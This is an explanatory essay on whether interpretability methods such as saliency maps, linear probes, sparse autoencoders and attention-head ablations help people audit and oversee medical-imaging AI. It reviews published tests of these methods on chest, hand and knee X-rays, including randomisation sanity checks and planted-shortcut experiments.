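# Does Understanding How Vision Models Work Help Oversee Medical-Imaging AI?

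## What overseeing a medical-imaging model involves, and what explanations offer

Medical-imaging AI is software that reads X-rays, scans or tissue slides and reports findings, usually to a doctor. Most of it now uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the answers supplied with a large set of example images. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and a radiologist might not accept that rule. A network can learn a shortcut, which is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a hospital code stamped in the corner of a chest X-ray. A network that relies on the stamp does well on images from hospitals in its training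 data and fails without warning at a new one.

For more than a decade, researchers have built methods to explain such networks, from heat maps laid over the image to experiments on the network's internal parts. These methods can be good science without having helped anyone oversee a medical model, and asking properly whether they have helped requires some vocabulary.

### From pixels to a flag

A chest X-ray reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A typical recent network cuts the grid into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. Near the end, the network condenses the activations into one list for the whole image,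 called the embedding. RAD-DINO, a network built for radiology, produces an embedding of 768 numbers.

An output layer then combines the embedding $h$ into one score per finding:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the fraction converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the sum for pneumonia is 0.85, the score is 0.70.

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. This X-ray would be flagged on the radiologist's screen at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.75. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, an audit of chest X-ray classifiers, Askari and Golnari (2026) chose the threshold that maximized the share of diseased patients flagged plus the share of healthy patients not flagged. A hospital more concerned about missed cases than false alarms would choose a lower threshold, and the same network would then make different errors.

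Products of this kind are on sale. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The product builds on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. In September 2026 the list had 1,614 devices, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency authorised 335 devices in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015. Radiology's share of authorisations has fallen slightly, from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, according to Lee and Youn (2026) in *Clinical Specialty Expansion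 of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*.

These figures count regulatory filings, so an updated version of an old product can appear as a new entry. The radiology panel handles software that plans radiation treatment as well as software that looks for disease. The FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource" (quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). As Lee and Youn put it, "authorization is not adoption", and the list doesn't show how many hospitals use a product. Evidence about patients is scarcer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only three of those devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

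### Three jobs of oversight

Oversight here means finding a model's faults before use, catching its errors in use, and deciding whether a company may sell it or keep it in service. Different people do these jobs, using different information.

An auditor, who may work for the developer, a hospital or a university, has the model, thousands of images and a few weeks. An explanation helps the auditor if it reveals a fault that an ordinary performance test on the same data would have missed, or if it describes a known fault precisely enough for someone to fix it. An explanation that only illustrates a fault the test had already found may be useful for teaching, but it doesn't help the auditor.

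A clinician has one patient, a few minutes and no confirmed diagnosis to check the software's advice against. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is different from trusting the software more. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a radiologist accepts 80 of the right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. If a heat map leads her to accept 88 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, she agrees with the software more often but catches only one of its errors instead of five.

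An explanation in the documents a manufacturer submits helps a regulator if it could change the decision, for instance by leading the agency to refuse the device, limit which patients it may be used for, or ask for another test. In the United States, most such devices go through a process that requires "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes. Performance testing is part of that comparison.

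In all three jobs, an older and easier alternative to explanations is to run the model on cases with known answers and count its errors.

### What counting can and cannot catch

The usual summary of such a count is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.0. Because the AUROC averages over all such pairs of patients, it can be high even when the model performs poorly on a small group.

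Here is an invented case. A test set holds 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, and only 10 of those 100 are young. An older diseased patient outscores a random healthy patient 98% of the time. A younger diseased patient does so 50% of the time, which is guessing. The AUROC is

$$0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.50=0.932$$

and most readers would call that a strong result. After someone sets a threshold, the counts might look like this:

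| Patients | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, diseased | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Younger, diseased | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Older, healthy | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Younger, healthy | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 938 | 94% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, here 20%. Splitting by age alone would not have exposed the problem. The model is right for 287 of the 310 younger patients, or 93%, because most of them are healthy. The auditor has to split by age and disease together, and the estimate will be rough because only ten younger patients have the disease.

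External validation tests a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It is the natural check for problems like the corner stamp, because the stamp is no longer associated with the disease at a new hospital, so accuracy drops. It is less helpful for the younger patients in the table, because testing at a second hospital with the same mix of ages could give the same 0.93. Foundation models also make it harder to know which data are external. RAD-DINO's training data include CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, so Askari and Golnari do not treat its CheXpert results as a clean test.

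Counting a model's errors by subgroup works when somebody has already thought of the right subgroup, labelled it and collected enough cases. Explanations can help most when nobody has done this.

### Where, what and how

Explanations of image models address one of three questions: which part of the image influenced the answer, what concept the network represented, or how the network computed its answer.

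A saliency map is a heat map over an image that is meant to show which regions influenced the model's output. Most methods compute it from how strongly the model's score responds to changes in the pixels or in a layer's activations. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* gives an example from hip X-rays in which the map highlights the hip joint. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how far the socket covers it, and the difference would matter to a surgeon.

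The methods also differ in how many decisions they cover. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that heat maps and related methods grew out of the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" They contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the internal parts of a network compute in order to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. A clinician with one patient needs to know why the model made a particular decision, while auditors and regulators mostly need the general explanation because they are judging thousands of future decisions at once. A method may well be useful for one of these groups and useless for another.

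### Probes, and the gap between encoded and used

The simplest way to find out what a network represents is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the network's activations contain a given piece of information. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. For example, a researcher collects embeddings for a few thousand patients of known sex and fits a weighted sum that separates the men from the women. If the sum works on new patients, the embeddings contain their sex in a form that is easy to extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers.

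Probes can predict patient demographics surprisingly well. Askari and Golnari probed three networks with CheXpert images and measured each probe by AUROC, averaged over categories for age and race. Probes on RAD-DINO's embeddings scored 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for self-reported race. Those on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, scored nearly as high, at 0.98, 0.85 and 0.76.

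It is easy to infer too much from such a number, because information can be encoded without being used. Suppose a teacher knows every pupil's handwriting. A quiz could show that she recognises who wrote each exam script, but not that she marks the pupils she likes more generously, since she may follow the answer key exactly. To find out, the school would have to type up the scripts, ask her to mark them again and compare the marks.

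Networks show the same gap. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examined the directions along which a disease classifier's activations varied most. Differences by sex appeared in the strongest direction, and differences by race mainly in the third and fourth. Yet plots of the classifier's final outputs showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cautions that finding an attribute in a model's embeddings is not enough to conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut. It also found that, for some models, a linear probe could not recover race but a small neural network could, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

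Askari and Golnari used LEACE, which edits embeddings so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute, to erase sex, race and age together. They then repeated their audit of underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels an image "No Finding" when there is something to find. For classifiers built on BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than the rate for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher afterwards. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. AUROC dropped by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

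That is decent evidence that age-related information contributed to the gap, and better evidence than any probe could supply. It doesn't show what the original classifiers did, because repeating the audit meant training new output layers on the edited embeddings. The result therefore describes what a classifier does when it never had the information. The erasure also targeted three attributes at once, and the estimates rest on three training runs. Erasure was incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's edited embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994. Sex was the attribute that probes read most easily, yet the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes was close to zero both before and after the erasure, so an attribute can be easy to read from the embeddings without producing a substantial gap.

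### Features without a list of suspects

To use a probe, someone has to think of a feature to test for, such as the patient's sex, the hospital, or a stamp on the image, and label images for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find features without choosing or labeling them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active items from a long list of features, which people then try to name.

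The list has to be long because a single activation rarely represents just one concept. In an example from Khosravi, a unit in a chest X-ray model might respond both to a collapsed lung and to fluid around the lung. The usual hypothesis is that networks overlap concepts in their activations, which lets them represent more concepts than they have activations.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, apply the standard version to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

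$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be fully off. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss.

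A toy case with made-up numbers shows the trade. Let the network have two activations and the SAE three features, A, B and C, which the decoder maps to the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Set $b_{pre}$ to zero. The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets −0.5, −0.5 and 0. One X-ray produces $x$ = (3.4, 3.7). Then:

- A receives 3.4 − 3.7 − 0.5 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0.
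- B receives −3.4 + 3.7 − 0.5 = −0.2, also 0.
- C receives 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0.

Only C is active. The decoder rebuilds the X-ray as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.25. A different encoder could describe the same X-ray perfectly with A at 3.4 and B at 3.7, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7.1 = 1.42, so training pushes the encoder toward the description with one feature. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.75 for one feature and 0.71 for two, so training pushes toward two. Which features an SAE finds therefore depends partly on the $\lambda$ that the researcher chose.

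Renzulli and colleagues expanded 512 activations into 8,192 features, of which roughly 16 were active for a typical image. About 30% of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated. The training used no text, so the researchers named each feature by having MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, describe what the X-rays that activated it most strongly had in common. They then tested each name by asking MedGemma to pick out the activating images from a set in which half the images activated the feature, so guessing would score 50%. The best feature, "severe pulmonary edema" with some additions, reached 82%, and 21 distinct descriptions passed 70%. An auditor can use these descriptions as leads, especially those about devices and tubes rather than disease, because shortcuts tend to involve such features.

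A well-worded feature name can also hide a poor fit between the SAE and the network's activations. One demanding test is to replace the true activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much performance falls. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this in 2024 with a 16-million-feature SAE on the language model GPT-4, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anything missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the list of features, and that could include a shortcut.

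### Heads, ablations and circuits

The remaining question, how the network gets from image to score, takes researchers into the machinery. In a transformer, the design behind most current foundation models, the parts that attract most attention are the attention heads. An attention head sets which image patches pass information to which others. For each patch $i$ it computes weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1 over all patches $j$, and gives patch $i$ the weighted sum

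$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information on offer from patch $j$. A head with a large weight on the corner of an X-ray is moving information out of that corner.

A plot of attention weights shows where information could flow, but not whether the model's output depends on it, because later layers may ignore what the attention head passes on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore groups attention plots with heat maps and reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on the model.

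The basic intervention is ablation, which means switching off an internal part of the model to see whether the output changes. A gentler form replaces the part's activation with the one it would have had on another image. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as substituting a counterfactual activation and measuring the effect. Suppose a model gives an X-ray with a hospital stamp a pneumonia score of 0.80, and a copy with the stamp painted over a score of 0.30. The researcher runs the stamped image again, but gives one attention head the output it had on the clean copy. If the score falls to 0.35, most of the stamp's influence passes through that head. If it stays at 0.79, almost none does, even if the head's attention plot highlights the stamp.

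A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that researchers have shown to carry out one identifiable computation. Finding one influential attention head does not yet identify a circuit, because researchers must also show what feeds into it and what later parts do with its output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that locates the variables and pathways involved, breaks the behaviour into parts, predicts new examples and holds up under interventions. By that standard, saliency maps, attention plots and probes can provide clues but do not by themselves count as mechanistic explanations.

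Few accounts of any large network meet that standard. Attention heads often do several unrelated jobs, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so switching one off to remove a fault may remove something useful too. Tracing circuits also remains slow manual work, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). But an auditor may not need a whole circuit. An auditor who knows that one head carries the stamp's influence can disable that head and test the model again. One who only suspects that the corner is the problem could crop it off every image, which might work as well and requires no knowledge of the network.

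## Saliency maps tested on chest X-rays

Before auditors can test a network by cropping the corner off every X-ray, they need a reason to suspect that the network relies on the corner. They usually look for such regions with a saliency map. Software can draw one in seconds for almost any trained network, and the result resembles something a radiologist might sketch. Since 2018, researchers have been testing in earnest whether these maps also show what the network did.

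### How software draws the map

The simplest kind is the gradient map. Let $S$ be the network's score for one finding, taken before the last step converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and let $x$ be the image. The map is

$$E_{grad}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

which gives each pixel a number: how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, yields all the numbers at once. For a toy network that scores two pixels as $S=3x_1-0.5x_2$, the map is (3, −0.5) whatever the image. In a real network the numbers differ from image to image, and they hold only for very small changes to the image at hand.

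Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar method in medical papers, starts from a later stage of a convolutional network. This older design slides small filters across the image, and its last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids called channels. Each channel $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the channel's $Z$ cells, and adds the weighted channels together:

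$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Suppose a pneumonia classifier ends in two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to hazy patches and channel 2 to sharp straight edges:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients for the four cells of channel 1 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so $\alpha_1$ = 0.5. Those for channel 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so $\alpha_2$ = −0.2. Then

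$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&-0.4\\0.5&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The finished map is bright at the top left and faint at the bottom left. The edges on the right lowered the score, but ReLU sets their cells to zero, so the map doesn't show them.

Averaging can even hide a channel completely. If the gradients for channel 2 were 0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, they would average to zero and the channel would drop out of the map, although strengthening either edge on the right would lower the score considerably. The map is also coarse. When a 14 × 14 grid is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 140 pixels across.

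Most of the other methods in these tests modify the gradient map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the real one, then multiplies the total by the real image. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which produces crisp, attractive pictures, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM map.

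### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that some visually appealing saliency maps had little connection to the network they were meant to explain. Their randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised a bird should change. In the main version, they randomised the weights in steps, starting at the output and moving towards the input, and drew a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs. In a variant, they randomised only a single layer.

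They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without the plus and minus signs, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which later studies of X-rays adopted. For a patch of one map and the matching patch of the other, the index is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2m_1m_2+k_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2c+k_2}{v_1+v_2+k_2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mean values of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their variances, $c$ the covariance between them, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no common structure score about 0.

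Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of its values scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the image many randomization steps later. The method multiplies by the input image, so the bird stays visible even when the numbers multiplied by it are random.

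In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The failing methods produced images much like those from an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a reader could easily mistake those outlines for an explanation.

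### What is left of the test

The first objection was to the choice of images. In pictures of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond to it. Similar maps before and after randomisation therefore need not discredit the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two lists. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. It therefore passed this test, as it did their others, and so did the plain gradient.

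Two further results narrow the criticism to certain saliency methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights, which points to modifications such as discarding negative values as the cause of the failures. For integrated gradients, rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

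Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the randomisation test is scored. They took 1,000 photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, and measured how far the network's score fell. If a map has found what the network relies on, blurring those regions should lower the score. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this measure than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, although it had done worse on the randomisation test.

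They offer two explanations. One is that noisy maps do well on the similarity index. If a method outputs meaningless speckle, the covariance $c$ is about zero and the second factor in the formula is close to zero, so a random-number generator would get a top score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their good result.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth stretch of lake, the layers above them can't either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. According to their formula, if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it under random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, randomising a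 layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should also stay much the same.

Both sets of critics accept the original premise that a map cannot explain what the network learned if it would look the same whatever the weights. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check but stop using it to rank the methods that pass. That seems right to me only if we add Yona and Greenfeld's point that a failure on one task may come from the task itself, so a method should be tested again on different images before anyone discards it.

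### Eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to radiology and added three others. They trained convolutional networks on 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, then produced saliency maps with eight methods. Both datasets include the location of the disease, marked with outlines for pneumothorax and boxes for pneumonia.

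They measured how well a map finds the disease by treating each pixel as a separate yes-or-no answer. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is roughly the share of the image that the disease covers, which is small for a collapsed lung.

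The low baseline was a single picture averaging all the marked areas in the training and validation images, used unchanged for every patient. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI did significantly better, scoring 0.224 and 0.519. The worst method, a smoothed form of integrated gradients, scored 0.024 and 0.160. Networks trained directly to mark the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596. A hospital that wants to know where the disease is should therefore buy a model trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues also recommend.

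In the randomisation test, a method passed if its maps from the trained and random networks were less alike than the trained network's maps of two different patients. The researchers also trained the same type of network twice, and a different type once, and checked whether the maps agreed, using an SSIM of 0.5 as the low threshold. The table gives the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

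| Method | Beats the average picture | Randomisation test | Same network type, trained twice | Different network type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
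| Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | pass / pass | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |

XRAI, the best method at finding disease, failed the randomisation test on both collections, while guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018, passed on both. These results fit the objection that the test's outcome depends on the task, and the pass mark may also have contributed. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, so maps of different patients may look alike. That would raise the similarity score that a method must fall below to pass.

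On the pneumonia images, guided backpropagation located the disease no better with a trained network than with a random one, and the two SmoothGrad variants did better with the random one. Evidently, a map can change when the weights change even if it never carried useful information about the disease.

The repeatability columns deserve less weight because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and accurate maps of them would then differ. SmoothGrad maps from two trainings of the same network on the pneumothorax images had an SSIM of only 0.176, but that doesn't by itself show that the maps are inaccurate. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't have to match.

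Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied four such criteria to AI for musculoskeletal diagnoses, and again no method met all four. Five passed the sensitivity test, including integrated gradients and XRAI, the two that had failed the randomisation test on both chest X-ray collections. A hospital can't assume that a method's result on one kind of image holds for another.

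### Misplacing the disease and misreporting the model

A radiologist is a more natural benchmark for saliency maps than an average picture, which is a low bar. The study that produced CheXlocalize, a public set of expert outlines on CheXpert images, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others drew a second set as the human benchmark. One measure was overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. The other was the hit rate, how often the hottest point on the map fell inside the reference outline.

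Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination. On average, its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, which are often small, overlap was 76% lower. Maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape, as expected from a 14 × 14 grid, and better when the classifier was more confident. Their overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed or airless area of lung). Radiologists don't agree perfectly on where such findings end, and even their highest average overlap, for an enlarged heart, was 0.72.

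The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The classifier's AUROC was 0.969, but the hottest point on the map landed on a device only 36% of the time. This score can't be used to tell whether the classifier identifies patients with devices by something else in the image, or uses the devices but Grad-CAM fails to highlight them.

The same ambiguity affects every test that compares a map with the location of disease. Take two pneumonia classifiers with equally good AUROCs, one that relies on the lungs and one that relies on a hospital stamp. An accurate map of the second would highlight the stamp. It would score very badly for locating pneumonia, but it would show an auditor the classifier's flaw. An inaccurate map of the first might also highlight the stamp, and the auditor would then reject a sound classifier. The worst case for patients would be an inaccurate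 map of the second that highlighted the lungs, because the auditor might then approve a flawed classifier.

So when a map misplaces the disease, the fault may lie in the model. The map itself is at fault if it misrepresents the model. To detect this, researchers have to change the model or its output and check whether the map changes accordingly. The randomisation test does this by changing the model's weights. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) did it by changing the image.

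The researchers worked with 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans. They made tiny alterations to the images, some meant to change the classifier's prediction and others meant to change the saliency map, and checked whether the other output changed too. A summary from the Radiological Society of North America, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), describes prediction–saliency correlation as the correlation between the size of the change in the prediction and the size of the change in the map. It would be 1 if the two always moved together. On the chest X-rays, the best of seven methods scored 0.25 when the alterations were meant to change the prediction and 0.12 when they were meant to change the map.

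Zhang and colleagues also tested a prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal workings. Their alterations to the X-rays lowered its AUROC by 8.6% but did not affect its saliency map. Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

An unchanged map may still be accurate. A classifier could use the same patch of lung before and after the alteration and reach a different answer, and a map that shows only location should then stay the same. The alterations were also designed to cause trouble, and ordinary X-rays don't contain them. But whether or not the map was accurate, a clinician could not have told from it that the classifier's output had become less reliable.

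### Newer networks

These tests used convolutional networks, while most current foundation models are transformers. The evidence on transformers is thinner and mostly concerns which parts of the image the maps highlight. In 2025, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* compared a transformer with a convolutional ResNet on three collections of 3D scans. A radiologist who did not know which method produced each map rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of the ResNet. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The study found the transformer's attention maps more informative.

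The better maps are more useful to someone who wants help finding the lesion. But the comparison changed both the network and the explanation method, so the maps could be better because the classifier relies more on the lesion, because the method shows more accurately what the classifier relies on, or both.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does report the randomisation test, on HiT, a transformer designed to explain its answers patch by patch, though not for medical images. Randomising the weights changed the maps greatly. The paper presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that, because maps showing only speckle would also have passed.

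*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, reports that researchers still often choose Grad-CAM and the closely related Grad-CAM++ because the results are easy to visualise. It describes such explanation tools as potentially unstable and sensitive to how the image is prepared, and advises against treating them as proof that a model is safe.

### Planted shortcuts

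A coarse saliency map could still be useful to an auditor if it exposed shortcuts. Researchers can test this by deliberately training a network to rely on a shortcut, then checking whether the map reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis without being told that it depends on a hospital tag in the X-ray.

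They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and to grade knee X-rays, and added a dog-breed task for comparison. They pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the percentage it reassigned to the class associated with the shortcut. They called a network reliant if this percentage was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

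When the engineer knows about the tag, she can make saliency maps of tagged images and check whether they highlight it. They usually do, but they also tend to highlight the tag when the network ignores it. The table gives the average similarity between the actual map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand, network relies on tag | Hand, normal network | Knee, network relies on tag | Knee, normal network |
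|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

With SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays, the difference is 0.01. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not rely on it (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer looking at a single map could hardly tell whether the network relied on the tag. The researchers had originally sorted the networks by pasting the tag onto clean images and counting how many answers changed. That test separates the networks by a wide margin and doesn't require a map.

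That check requires knowing about the tag, so the maps would be most useful for finding a shortcut nobody suspects. In that case, the engineer looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for such images from networks that relied on a shortcut and from normal networks, and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal the problem. Their numbers are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal version of her network to compare with, and the repeatability results on chest X-rays show that maps can differ this much between two trainings of the same network. The methods also failed to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

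They also gave the task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people a little more cautious, but only one group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. That group had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as the tag.

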